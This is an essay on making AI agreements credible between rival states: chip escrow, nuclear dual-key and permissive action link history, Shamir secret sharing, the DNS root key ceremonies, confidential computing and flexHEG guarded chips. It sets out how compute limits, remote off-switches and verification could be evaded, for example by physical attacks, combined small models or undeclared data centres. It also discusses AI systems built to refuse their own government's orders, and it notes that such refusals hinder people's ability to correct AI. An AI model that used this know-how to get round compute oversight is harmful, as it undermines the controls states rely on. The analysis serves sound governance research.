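Penalties that large are hard to arrange. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States gained from it, and other governments might no longer be able to punish the United States. They think some deterrent would remain, because ruling the world as a tyrant may be less attractive than being admired for sharing the benefits of AI, but they don't expect it to be strong enough. The advantage of a deposit is that a state that breaks its promise loses something concrete, whatever anyone thinks of its conduct.

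They also worry that a restrained government may become aggressive, or give way to one that is, before it gains the power. If the chance of this is *p*, and the rival would lose *L* from being dominated, the rival waits only if

*p* ≤ *c*/*L*

With *c* = 40 and *L* = 100, it tolerates a chance of up to 40 per cent. This limit matters only when the penalty is too small, because if *m* ≥ *V*, even an aggressive government keeps the promise. In that case, a change of government does no harm unless the new one wants dominance more than the parties had allowed for. Rivals should therefore care more about the size of the deposit than about the character of whoever makes it. Reagan inherited most of the duties in the Algiers Accords on the day the hostages left and carried them out after a month's review, but breaking them would have gained him little.

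For the near future, Patell and Guest suggest weaker measures. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI models should behave. It could also appoint officials with a record of restraint, and give Congress more oversight of secret weapons programmes, first strikes and covert action. A president who cites extraordinary circumstances can limit notice of a covert operation to eight members of Congress, and can keep renewing that restriction. Patell and Guest do not expect any single measure to be enough, but think that several together might be.

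### Taking the option away

A foreclosure guarantee makes a later attack very difficult or impossible, and it reassures rivals completely if they are confident that it works. Patell and Guest consider two such guarantees for AI. Developers could build systems that lack the most threatening abilities, such as designing new weapons, or systems that have these abilities but refuse to use them against other countries, even on their own government's orders. Developers cannot yet make such refusals reliable, and a foreign inspector would find it even harder to confirm that they are.

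The guarantee would also have to cover each system's successors. A system could refuse to help build a new one unless the new one carried the same guarantee, and so on through every generation. Patell and Guest point out that this would be technically very hard and dangerous, because people need to be able to correct an AI system whose goals turn out to be wrong. Whoever controlled the method could use it to lock in bad principles as easily as respect for sovereignty.

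Another possibility is what the engineer Eric Drexler called an active shield, a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. The shield has to detect an attack, so its owner could fake one to unlock it, and an enemy could hide a real one to keep it locked. A missile that disables itself over certain countries is simpler, because it only has to detect its own location. The rival would still need to believe that the owner had few other weapons.

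Patell and Guest's remaining idea, automatic degradation, would lock or destroy some of a state's important assets if sensors detected that it had struck first. They cite the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme as a rough precedent. Any party could report a serious breach to the UN Security Council, and UN sanctions would then return unless the Council voted within thirty days to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto continued relief but could not use its veto to stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany started this process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. Under the League of Nations' mandates, by contrast, South Africa could block action against itself with a single vote.

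### Chips as the deposit

Patell and Guest begin their escrow proposal by asking when the depositor should get its property back. If the custodian has to return a deposit in 2035, an aggressive state can behave well until 2035, collect it and attack. They therefore look for something that the United States could leave in escrow indefinitely and still use. They suggest that it put a large number of AI chips in a country over which it has little control, and run its models on them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

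Another proposal is to return the deposit a fixed time after AI reaches an agreed level of ability, which would give rivals a limited period of safety in which to catch up or negotiate. That might be enough for a rival two years behind, but would be little use to one falling further behind.

The next difficulty is the size of the deposit. Patell and Guest fear that any sum a government would agree to today might be trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer, an instance of the power shift problem. They suggest that the deposit could grow with the American economy or consist of things that AI cannot make more abundant, such as treasured historical objects. But the threat of losing the original Declaration of Independence seems unlikely to deter a government that was ready to dominate the world.

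Chips are better than cash in this respect, because a chip becomes more valuable as the models it can run become more capable. But a fixed deposit of chips soon becomes a small share of a growing total. Suppose the United States starts with half its computing power abroad, doubles its total every year and adds nothing to the deposit. The share abroad falls to a quarter after one year and about 6 per cent after three. To maintain the share, the United States would have to keep adding chips, as Iran had to keep adding money, and it might stop for a reason similar to Iran's, that the deposit was already large enough.

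The chips at home also limit the penalty. If the host destroyed half of America's computing power, the United States could run copies of the same models on the other half, which could still be more than any rival had. A rival should therefore consider what the United States could do with its remaining chips, as well as the value of the lost ones. If nearly all its advanced chips were abroad, losing them might also leave the United States without enough computing power to continue the attack.

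The United States might also take its deposited chips back by force, with the new weapons it was using against the rival. Patell and Guest answer that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed the attack, so the United States would have to strike the host and the rival at the same moment. That is harder than attacking only the rival, but a state with an overwhelming advantage might manage it. The United States might also disable the explosives or power switches beforehand through a cyberattack.

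Even if the host could act in time, it might not want to. It would be asked to provoke the most powerful country in the world on behalf of a rival that had perhaps already lost. Automatic degradation could help. For example, the chips could stop working unless the host renewed its approval each day. The host could then impose the penalty by doing nothing, and an attack that knocked out its government would also trigger the penalty.

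Patell and Guest acknowledge that the proposal seems very unlikely to be adopted soon. They present it as something to study in case the danger of a preventive war becomes much more serious.

### What the host could take

The host would itself be tempted to seize the chips. A million advanced chips at $30,000 each would cost $30 billion, roughly Iceland's annual output. The Bank of England had nearly $8 billion of Iranian assets in 1981, but stealing them would have ruined its business with every other central bank and would not have made Britain stronger than the United States. A host that seized the chips could use them for its own AI. If it could also copy the model weights from them, the arrangement would give a second country the capability that everybody feared.

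One remedy is to let the host destroy the chips but not use them. The chips could require both the host's approval and a regularly renewed code from the United States. A host that stole them would then be unable to run them, and if the United States stopped sending the code, it would lose only its own computing power. Similarly, on 20 January 1981, the money was in London and neither government could take it alone. The remedy works only if the code requirement can withstand engineers who have physical access to the chips and years to work on them.

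A host that can only destroy the chips could still demand money or political favours for leaving them alone, and the rival could bribe it to claim that the United States had broken its promise. The United States could also bribe the host not to act after a real breach. With the figures used above, dominance is worth 200 to the United States and avoiding it is worth 100 to the rival, so the United States could outbid the rival. Schelling's seller could likewise pay the third party for a release.

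Dividing the chips equally among five countries would reduce these risks. One dishonest host could destroy only a fifth of the deposit, and the United States would have to bribe or disable all five hosts to save all of it. But the hosts would have to be independent of each other and of the United States, which rules out many obvious candidates. The United Arab Emirates, for example, has the money and electricity for very large data centres, but it needs American permission to import the best chips, and American forces are stationed there.

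One country can house the chips while another party decides whether a breach has occurred. In 1981 the money was held in Britain, a close American ally, and Iran accepted this because the order to release it had to come from Algeria. An AI agreement could put the chips in countries with good security and power supplies, and let a body chosen by both rivals rule on breaches. This would still work only if the data centre's staff obeyed that body's orders, as well as the host country, whose police could reach them first.

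## Nuclear weapons that needed two keys

A data centre's staff can ignore an order from an international body, but engineers can build equipment that one party's staff cannot operate alone. Under dual-key control of nuclear weapons, two parties each hold a key, and firing the weapon requires both. The United States adopted this method in the late 1950s, when it wanted allied crews to be able to fire American warheads that American law did not let it give them.

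### The Thor missiles in Britain

Between 1959 and 1963 Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) operated 60 American Thor missiles, which had a range of 1,500 miles and warheads nearly a hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The McMahon Act, a 1946 law on atomic secrets, kept the warheads under American control, according to Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom*.

In February 1958 the British and American governments agreed that any launch would be "a matter for joint decision". Jones (2024), in *A matter of joint decision*, describes a second agreement that June on how the prime minister and the president would consult before using American weapons based in Britain. The two keys added a physical barrier to these promises. Twigge and Scott (2000), in *The Other Other Missiles of October*, explain that an RAF officer's key started the launch sequence and an American officer's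 key armed the warhead. Each officer took orders from his own air force. Without the American key, the British could at best have launched a missile that would not explode, and the Americans could not have launched one without the British key.

The American veto was weaker than the British one. In 1960 an RAF officer accidentally armed a Thor missile by leaning on the American keyway. Engineers then fixed the fault in every missile, but another launch officer recalled that finding ways round the dual key was "a game we all played". Twigge and Scott think a British crew might have managed to arm its missiles in a crisis, though they found no sign that any crew considered it. They think it virtually inconceivable that the Americans could have launched against British wishes, because only one American took part in each launch. A rival with a key to an AI data centre should therefore also want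 many of its own engineers inside.

The original plan kept the warheads apart from the missiles, which would have given the United States much firmer custody. But preparing a missile would have taken 57 hours with the warheads in central storage and 24 hours with them at the main bases, compared with 15 minutes with them already fitted. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, so in May 1960 the warheads went onto the missiles. The US secretary of state, Christian Herter, had received a warning that this made "exclusive" American custody a fiction. Britain also held one of the two keys, so it could claim exclusive custody on the same grounds.

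A government's veto also depends on whether it can reach the officer with the key. Sir Kenneth Cross, who commanded Britain's bombers and Thors during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, said he repeatedly tried to contact the Air Ministry and got no response, but one of his senior officers remembered continuous contact. Either way, Cross could attack the Soviet Union on his own authority under certain conditions.

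### A lone sentry and a coded lock

Custody was looser elsewhere in Europe. Late in 1960, members of the US Congress toured NATO bases and saw allied aircraft ready to take off with American nuclear bombs on board. At a German airfield the physicist Harold Agnew, who was advising them, asked the young American sentry what he would do if the pilots tried to leave without permission. In both accounts of the conversation, Agnew then told him to shoot the bomb, but the accounts differ on the sentry's answer. Ross Anderson's *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of his textbook on security engineering, quotes a version in which the sentry said he would shoot the pilot. In Agnew's recollection, from the National Security Archive's *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*, the sentry was unsure.

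Representative Chet Holifield, who led the tour, later called the arrangement "just a token custody on our part" at a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962). He worried about spies, saboteurs, and what he called a "Colonel's Revolt" in an unstable allied country. According to the National Security Archive, President John F. Kennedy wondered whether the arrangements were legal and stopped sending more weapons to NATO allies until there were plans to lock them.

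The lock that Agnew proposed became known as a permissive action link. It sits inside the weapon and blocks the arming circuit until someone enters the right code. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), Kennedy ordered locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, including those held by American forces.

His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had listed four possible aims for a lock, in order of difficulty: stopping a deranged individual, satisfying the law on American control, preventing American or allied troops from using a weapon without orders in a crisis, and making a weapon useless to a group or government that seized it. Wiesner thought the available locks would probably stop an individual and would deter troops. He did not think they could defeat a captor with time to work on the weapon unless it destroyed itself when tampered with. Later designs disabled the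 weapon after tampering or too many wrong codes, but in 1981 about half the American weapons in Europe still had mechanical combination locks.

None of these locks stops the government that holds the codes from using the weapons. Wiesner noted that commanders could keep the code at any level, and could even give it to the American officer guarding the weapon, which would restore the readiness and control of the old arrangement. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, claimed that Strategic Air Command had set the codes for its missiles in the United States to eight zeros so that they would not slow a launch. The Air Force denied it. From Moscow's point of view, the locks made it less likely that a Turkish or German officer would start a nuclear war, but did nothing to stop an American president from starting one. Similarly, if a host state put a lock on an AI system and kept the only code,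 its rivals would worry less about thieves and rogue employees but would have no more reason to trust the state itself.

### The warheads Ukraine inherited

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, newly independent Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory. Time counted 1,650 warheads, and other counts of the long-range weapons reach about 1,900. Most were on 176 long-range missiles, and the rest were for bombers. Ukraine also had thousands of smaller tactical weapons, which were easier to store and maintain. A former Ukrainian intelligence chief told RFE/RL that Russia was determined to remove the tactical weapons "at any cost", and it had done so by May 1992.

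The long-range weapons stayed in Ukraine, but Moscow kept the launch codes. Ukraine at first announced it would seek operational control. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Russian officers replied that interfering with their command systems would be a direct military threat to Russia. In mid-1993 many of the missile troops, including units that physically held warheads, swore allegiance to Ukraine.

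Estimates of how long Ukraine needed to gain control depended partly on what counted as control. Senior Russian officers, who had an interest in alarming the West, told Time that Ukraine would break the codes in six months to a year. Others allowed up to 18 months. The Belfer Center, a Harvard research institute, gives no figure but thinks Ukraine could have developed what it lacked "in a relatively short time". Keeping the weapons working was a bigger task. Ukraine had no warhead factory and had stopped letting Russian engineers service the missiles, so a lasting arsenal would probably have taken years and a lot of money. The codes gave Russia time but would not have stopped a capable state indefinitely.

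Physical possession of a weapon, the power to use it and the power to deny its use to others can belong to different parties. Specialists call the power to use a weapon positive control and the power to deny its use to others negative control. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, applies both terms to the former Soviet arsenal.

| Weapons | Possession | Power to use | Power to deny use |
|---|---|---|---|
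| Thor missiles in Britain | British crews had the missiles, American officers the warheads | Both governments together | Either government |
| Locked American bombs on German aircraft | German crews and American guards | Both governments, once Washington released the code | Washington by withholding the code, Germany by keeping the aircraft on the ground |
| Long-range missiles in Ukraine, 1993 | Increasingly Ukraine | Russia, if the crews obeyed | Russia by withholding the codes, Ukraine probably by obstructing the crews or cutting communications |

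Russia also promised, in an agreement signed in Minsk in December 1991, that its president would decide on any launch in agreement with the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. But Ukraine's soldiers and its access to the cables gave it a veto that did not depend on Russia keeping that promise.

### What Ukraine received in exchange

Ukraine gave up the weapons for economic aid and security assurances. It signed the Budapest Memorandum with Russia, the United States and Britain on 5 December 1994. According to Encyclopedia of Ukraine's *Budapest Memorandum*, the three powers promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, to refrain from force and economic coercion, never to use nuclear weapons against it, and to consult. They also promised to seek help for Ukraine from the UN Security Council, where each of them has a veto. Euromaidan Press (2014) points out that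 this last promise covered only a nuclear attack, and that the others mostly repeated the three powers' existing commitments under the UN Charter and the Helsinki Final Act.

The wording of the *Memorandum on Security Assurances in Connection with Ukraine's Accession to the Treaty* (1994) allowed different expectations. The official English text uses "assurances", which American diplomats chose because "guarantees" might have implied a duty to fight, but the UN's French translation uses *garanties*.

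By 1996 all the warheads were in Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's *Ukraine, Nuclear Weapons, and Security Assurances at a Glance*. In 2014 Russia seized Crimea. President Vladimir Putin suggested that a revolution in Kyiv had created a new state, with which Russia had no agreements. Similarly, Britain's change of recognition altered who could give orders about Venezuela's gold. Ukraine registered the memorandum with the UN in October 2014. In February 2022 Russia invaded the rest of the country.

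Iran released its hostages in 1981 only once the money had left American control. Ukraine handed over all the nuclear weapons it had within two years, in return for a promise that Russia had to keep forever. No custodian held a deposit that Russia would forfeit by breaking the promise, so the only penalty was whatever other governments chose to impose at the time.

Ukraine may still have been right to give up the warheads. If it had kept them, it would have faced isolation and perhaps a Russian attack before it gained control of them, which is the kind of preventive war that Fearon's model describes. Sinovets and Budjeryn's *Interpreting the Bomb* also questions whether Ukraine's leaders valued the weapons as a deterrent in the way American strategists would have. Ukraine gave up the option of a deterrent, and nobody can know whether it would have developed one in time to be useful. But a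 rival that gives up its ability to sabotage an AI system would be making a similar exchange, and should want a more reliable guarantee than a memorandum in return.

### A veto protects against use and not against refusal

A two-key system gives each party a veto. Suppose that each key holder has a chance *p* of approving a harmful use and a chance *r* of refusing, or being unable to approve, a justified one. If *n* key holders decide independently,

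*chance of harmful use = pⁿ*

*chance of blocking a justified use = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ*

If *p* and *r* are both 10 per cent, a second key cuts the chance of harmful use from 10 per cent to 1 per cent but raises the chance of blocking a justified use to 19 per cent. With five keys, the chances are 0.001 per cent and 41 per cent.

Anderson's chapter describes a veto that may have prevented a nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet submarine captain who thought war had begun wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at an American carrier. He needed the agreement of two other officers, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused.

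The chapter also shows why the calculation for harmful use can be far too optimistic. In 2007 American airmen mistakenly flew six live nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana after five successive checks failed, largely because people relied on one another and skipped steps. Rivals should check each other more carefully than colleagues do, since each expects the other to cheat, but allies may do worse because they often want the same thing. The two Thor keys gave the Soviet Union little protection against an attack that London and Washington both favoured, so a rival that fears an AI system needs a key of its own.

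A rival that holds a key, however, can block every use of the system. If it mainly wants nobody to use the system, it has no reason ever to consent, and the owner has paid for a system it cannot run. The owner will then prefer to stay out of the arrangement.

### When there is no time for a second key

Sandia National Laboratories, which develops safety devices for American warheads, describes the aim as weapons that always work when needed and never detonate otherwise. Each extra lock helps prevent an unwanted detonation but may also keep a weapon from working when it is needed. General Lyman Lemnitzer told Holifield's committee in 1962 that American forces could in effect be disarmed if bombing destroyed the headquarters that held their codes. From the late 1970s, American planners worried that a Soviet strike on Washington could leave the whole arsenal intact but unusable.

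They responded with backup arrangements in which groups of officials or commanders could jointly arm weapons, an idea that cryptographers developed into split keys. Britain keeps the means of arming its submarine missiles in safes on board, with a letter from the prime minister on when to use them. If the officers agree, they can fire without hearing from London. These measures work by moving the decision to people who are likely to survive, so the government at home loses its veto when it would matter most.

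NATO tried to settle in advance how much its members would consult in each kind of emergency before using nuclear weapons. Under guidelines adopted in Athens in 1962, members accepted that they would have very little chance to consult after a Soviet nuclear attack. They expected to consult after a large conventional attack, and made consultation a condition of using nuclear weapons against more ambiguous aggression. An AI agreement could sort emergencies in a similar way, but a party that wanted to act without the second key would then have a reason to exaggerate the emergency.

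Even when there is time to consult, a veto may weaken deterrence, since an enemy who doubts that all the key holders will agree has less to fear. If each of NATO's fifteen members independently had a 90 per cent chance of approving retaliation, the chance of unanimous approval would be only about 21 per cent. Jeffrey Michaels traces the dispute in *No Annihilation Without Representation* (2022). A 1958 American policy document insisted that NATO must not appear to give any member a veto. West German officials, whose country would have been the battlefield, wanted a say but also feared that too many fingers on the "safety catch" would make the threat less credible. In 1963 the strategist Klaus Knorr proposed letting five members decide by majority in wartime. The United States and Britain could then have been outvoted on using their own weapons, and hardly anyone would have believed that they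 would accept such a result.

In 1983 British ministers considered demanding a dual key for new American cruise missiles but decided against it, mainly because the demand would suggest they had lost confidence in the United States. They kept the older promise of joint decision. Britain may also have had an informal veto, because crews preferred to fire the missiles from sites outside their bases and needed British cooperation to get there.

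The deterrence argument is hard to test, since the Soviet Union never attacked NATO under any of these arrangements. It applies most clearly to weapons whose purpose is to threaten a quick response. A state that relied on an AI system to stop cyberattacks on its power grid would be foolish to let a rival veto each response. It could more safely share control over copying the model's weights or retraining it, because those decisions can usually wait a week.

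## Split keys and guarded chips: from the internet's root key to model weights

American planners who feared losing Washington wanted any few officials from a larger group to be able to act together. A split key allows the same thing through arithmetic. The key's owner divides a secret number among *n* holders so that any *k* of them can recover it, while any *k* − 1 of them learn nothing about it.

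*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, one for each possible group of five, because every such group must face at least one lock that none of its members can open. Each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir's scheme avoids this by using points on a curve instead of locks.

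### Any two holders out of three

Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The owner picks another number at random, here 3, and writes down the line

f(x) = 7 + 3x modulo 11

where "modulo 11" means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The three shares are f(1) = 10, f(2) = 13, which leaves 2, and f(3) = 16, which leaves 5.

Two points determine a line, so any two of the three holders can work out the secret. The first and second holders see the value change by 2 − 10 = −8 in one step, which is 3 modulo 11. One step back from 10 is 10 − 3 = 7, which is the secret. The second and third holders see a change of 5 − 2 = 3 in one step, and two steps back from 2 is 2 − 6 = −4, which is also 7 modulo 11. The first and third holders are two steps apart and see a change of 5 − 10 = −5, which is 6 modulo 11, so each step is again 3 and the secret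 is 7.

The first holder knows only that f(1) = 10. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10; if it were 1, the slope would be 9; and so on. Each possible secret fits exactly one slope, and the owner chose the slope at random, so all eleven secrets are equally likely, no matter how much computing power the holder has. To require *k* holders, the owner uses a polynomial of degree *k* − 1. For a real key, the prime is far larger than 11.

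A threshold can do better than a pair of keys. In the nuclear-key example, a second key cut the chance of a harmful use to 1 per cent but blocked a justified use 19 per cent of the time. If any three of five such holders can authorise use, each of these errors has about a 0.9 per cent chance of happening.

The drawback is that no single holder has a veto. Blocking takes *n* − *k* + 1 holders, here three, so a rival with one share could be outvoted. Shamir recommends his method for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", but warns that giving everyone a veto can paralyse a group. An AI agreement could combine the two approaches by requiring one piece of the key from each of two rivals and a third piece that any two of three neutral bodies can recover. Each rival would then have a veto, but the absence of one neutral body would not prevent the key from being used.

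In Shamir's scheme, the shares have to be combined somewhere before the key can be used. In his example, a company's cheque-signing machine reads three executives' cards, rebuilds the signature key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. Whoever built the machine could have made it keep a copy. Cryptographers have since found ways for holders to sign or decrypt together without rebuilding the key, but a decrypted file ends up on somebody's computer.

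### The key at the top of the internet's naming system

The best-documented example of shared control over a key comes from the Domain Name System, which turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses computers use. A forged answer could send a bank's customers to a thief's website, so operators can sign their records. Each signing key authenticates the one below it, starting from a single root key. ICANN, the American non-profit that coordinates internet names, manages the root key through an affiliate that performs the IANA functions.

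The root key is stored in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that can sign with a key without revealing it. The modules are in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. According to LACNIC's *15 Years Safeguarding the Internet Root*, a departing participant's account, ICANN holds four signing ceremonies a year. Each produces the signatures for about the next three months.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) gives two separate roles to outsiders, who must not be affiliated with ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign, the company that maintains the root records.

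| | Cryptographic officers | Recovery share holders |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Seven for each site | Seven |
| Needed to act | Three | Five |
| Enough to block | Five at one site | Three |
| What each holds | The key to a deposit box at the site, which contains a smart card | A share of the key that decrypts the backup |
| When they are needed | At every ceremony | Only after a disaster |

The recovery holders use secret sharing. The officers' cards activate the module, and the policy sets the same PIN, 11223344, for every card, so the protection comes from the cards and the safes. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists fourteen officers from 13 countries, including Chile, Sri Lanka, Tanzania and Zimbabwe, and only one is American. The recovery holders include one from China and two from the United States. They send IANA a yearly photograph of their share with a secret phrase, and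 IANA plans a new split if more than one share goes missing, according to IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*.

At a ceremony, an administrator follows a published script while a witness records every departure from it. Two other people open the safes, and an outside auditor attends. Members of the public may also attend, according to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*. The most recent ceremony took place in Culpeper on 12 November 2026 and produced signatures for the first quarter of 2027. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* provides the broadcast, footage from three audit cameras, the annotated script, the computer logs and a copy of the operating system used.

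ICANN has replaced the root key only twice. It postponed the first replacement from 2017 to October 2018 because many network operators had not updated their systems. The second took longer to prepare. ICANN generated a new key in 2023, abandoned it when it changed its security modules, and generated another in April 2024. That key became public in January 2025 and began signing on 11 October 2026, according to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. Four days later, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems. IANA will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

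A rival could copy much of this, especially the published script and the outside witnesses, but it should not copy the way ICANN chooses the holders. ICANN selects volunteers from the technical community, and no government appoints them to protect its interests. They can witness a ceremony but can't easily stop one, since five of the seven officers at a site would have to stay away. Each site also holds everything needed to use the key, including the officers' cards, so the American government could seize it all by getting a search warrant and drilling open the safes.

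That danger is tolerable for the root key because it signs public records. Anyone who looked could see a false signature, and network operators abroad could set their software to stop trusting the key. But model weights have to stay secret, and replacing the keys that protect them does not secure a copy that has already leaked.

### Encrypted weights and the machine that runs them

A short key can encrypt a file of any size, so the key can be split instead of the weights. A developer could encrypt the weights, divide the key among two rivals and a neutral body, require all three shares to decrypt them, and store copies of the encrypted file in several countries. A host that seized a copy could not read it. The founding states of a joint project could share weights this way too. The arrangement is also well suited to a model that everyone wants to keep out of use, since any holder could make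 the file permanently unreadable by destroying its share.

Encryption protects only the encrypted copy. The developer had readable weights before encrypting them and cannot easily prove that it deleted every other copy. The weights also have to be decrypted when someone wants to use the model, because ordinary chips can only calculate with the actual numbers. On a normal server, an administrator with enough access can read those numbers from memory.

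Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor sets aside a protected area that the server's owner and operating system cannot read, and encrypts whatever leaves it. Attestation lets the parties check what software is running inside. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key. When the software loads, the chip computes a short fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint together with a fresh random number from the party requesting the report. The random number prevents the operator from replaying an old report. If the signature is genuine and the fingerprint matches software both rivals have approved, they send their shares of the split key directly to the protected area.

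This gives each rival a veto over starting the model that doesn't depend on trusting the data centre's staff. A rival would still have to read the code closely to check that it is safe, since a fingerprint confirms only that the program is the one the rival approved.

Zhu and colleagues benchmarked Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips in 2024 and found that protection slowed most language-model queries by less than 7 per cent, mainly because of the encrypted traffic between the main processor and the AI chip. Large models need many chips working together, however, and Petrie, Aarne and colleagues noted in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) that protection on AI chips did not yet cover such jobs, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Researchers have also demonstrated physical attacks on protected chips, and a host state has unlimited physical access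 to the chips it holds.

Computing on data that stays encrypted would remove the need to trust the chip. In a toy version for addition, an owner who wants to add 5 and 3 disguises them by adding the secret numbers 7 and 10, and gives an operator 12 and 13. The operator returns 25, and the owner subtracts 17 to get 8. Fully homomorphic encryption, which the cryptographer Craig Gentry first showed how to build in 2009, also handles multiplication, and therefore any calculation.

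Computing on encrypted data is still far too slow for a frontier model. In 2024 Moon and colleagues needed about ten minutes on one chip to run BERT, a small language model from 2018, on an encrypted passage of 128 word fragments. Without encryption, a chip takes a few thousandths of a second, so their method was roughly 100,000 times slower. It encrypted the user's text but not the model, and encrypting the weights too would take more computation. For now, rivals who want to run a shared model have to trust some piece of hardware.

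### What a guarded chip could check

Petrie and colleagues propose hardware for this purpose called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. Britain's research agency ARIA commissioned the work. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second, simpler chip, the guarantee processor, which would handle all data going in or out. Tampering with the enclosure would erase the secret keys and could also destroy the AI chip. Like the later locks on nuclear weapons, the hardware is meant to withstand a captor who has time to work on it.

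The guarantee processor would issue signed receipts for the work its chip had done. Suppose three chips contribute 4, 3 and 2 units of computing to a training run with a limit of 10. Their processors could add these up and certify only that the total was below the limit. A rival would learn that the developer had respected the limit without learning anything else about the model.

Receipts can also help show what a data centre did not do. If it could have done 100 units of computing in a month, and receipts account for 97 units of permitted work and idle time, at most 3 units could have gone into secret work. Petrie and colleagues call this compute accounting.

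The processor could show roughly where it is by answering a signal from a known landmark. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a hundredth of a second proves that the processor is within 1,500 kilometres of the landmark. The processor could also run a rival's safety tests on a model and reveal only the score, or encrypt the weights so that only other approved devices could read them.

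Some versions of the design would only report. Others would refuse to run forbidden work, or would stop running when their licence expired. An expiring licence is the only reliable remote off-switch, because a chip's owner can block an order to stop but cannot forge a renewal. The monthly computing allowance, an idea drawn from the example of central banks, could be issued as a licence of this kind.

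The processor cannot detect how an answer is used after it leaves the chip. A search for weaknesses in power-grid software looks the same whether the operator means to repair them or exploit them. A developer could also evade a limit on model size by training several small models and combining them. Custody terms should therefore cover things the hardware can observe, such as which model ran, on which machines, for how long and with whose signatures. A promise never to use the model against a rival would still need another form of enforcement.

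### Who may change the rules

The rules have to change as AI changes, and whoever can change them has much of the power of a custodian. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests naming a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs. The factory would install their public keys in every guarantee processor, which would accept new rules only if all the approvers had signed them. Each version would expire after, say, three months, and a device that hadn't installed the next version would lock, so owners couldn't keep the old rules by refusing to update.

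Expiry makes blackmail possible. A state that had secretly found a way around the guards on its own chips could shut down everyone else's by refusing to sign anything. The proposed remedy lets a majority of approvers extend the existing rules when they cannot all agree on new ones. With three approvers, though, two could still withhold an extension to extract concessions from the third.

If a single signature were enough for an extension, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and quietly extend the old ones for its own data centre. One answer is to keep each approver's signing key inside a guarded device that numbers its signatures and will not sign two conflicting versions. Nobody has worked out the details of that device.

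Replacing unanimity with a supermajority would make the rules easier to update, but it would also let the other states pass rules that hurt one country, for example by slowing only the type of chip it used. The voting rule mattered to Russia in December 2025, when the EU moved the freeze on Russian reserves from unanimity to majority voting. A rival with serious doubts would probably insist on a veto over new rules and accept a majority for extensions.

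### Inspecting the design and the factory

Publishing the finished design would let any state's engineers study it, but subtle flaws are hard to spot. Many cryptographers suspect that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened a standard for generating random numbers. The flexHEG researchers therefore think suspicious states might insist on designing the hardware together from the start, with each side justifying every choice to the other.

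Inspectors would also have to check that factories built what the engineers had agreed on. Staff from each bloc could watch production, assign finished chips to testing centres at random and take a few apart. If they dismantle a fraction *p* of all chips, and an attacker has altered *m* of them, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ

If inspectors dismantle one chip in a thousand, they have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 altered chips, but only a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a single altered chip. Sampling could therefore deter a state from cheating on a training limit, which takes many chips, but would do little to deter it from stealing a model, which might take only one. The other defences, such as allocating chips to customers at random, matter more against theft.

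None of this is ready. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, wanted systems available at scale by 2027, in time for the largest planned data centres. But they estimated that once a manufacturer starts work, its chips with built-in guards would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace unguarded chips at the frontier. Changing the designs would take one to four years of that, and the rest is the time older chips would take to become obsolete. A manufacturer that started in January 2027 would finish between autumn 2030 and late 2034.

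Adding guards to existing servers would be faster but less secure. Engineers could replace the network card a server communicates through and protect the cabinet with seals and cameras. Petrie and colleagues expected American export rules to create demand for such products, but in May 2025 the Commerce Department dropped the rule they had in mind. The remaining demand comes mainly from companies that want to protect their own models, and they have less reason to pay for hardware that a foreign government would trust.

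### Proving that there is no other copy

A guarded chip can provide evidence only about itself, so a state could comply fully in its declared data centres while running an undeclared one. Hendrycks and colleagues expect satellites to find undeclared data centres easily, but Patell and Guest doubt it.

The flexHEG researchers would start with the factories, because few companies can make advanced chips. An international body would register production lines, chips and data centres, and inspect them at random. It would use manufacturers' sales records to count existing chips. Guarded chips would log when they were switched off, and owners would have to explain long gaps. Intelligence agencies would look for unexplained buildings and for AI researchers whose habits suddenly changed.

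*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concludes that it would be quite difficult to prove that no secret government data centre exists, partly because a government can pressure companies to falsify their records. It argues that inspectors could still reduce the amount of unaccounted-for computing power to a marginal level. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) reaches a similar view by different reasoning. It describes six largely independent layers of verification, including features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. A cheat would have to defeat several layers at once, though some of the technology for these layers does not exist yet.

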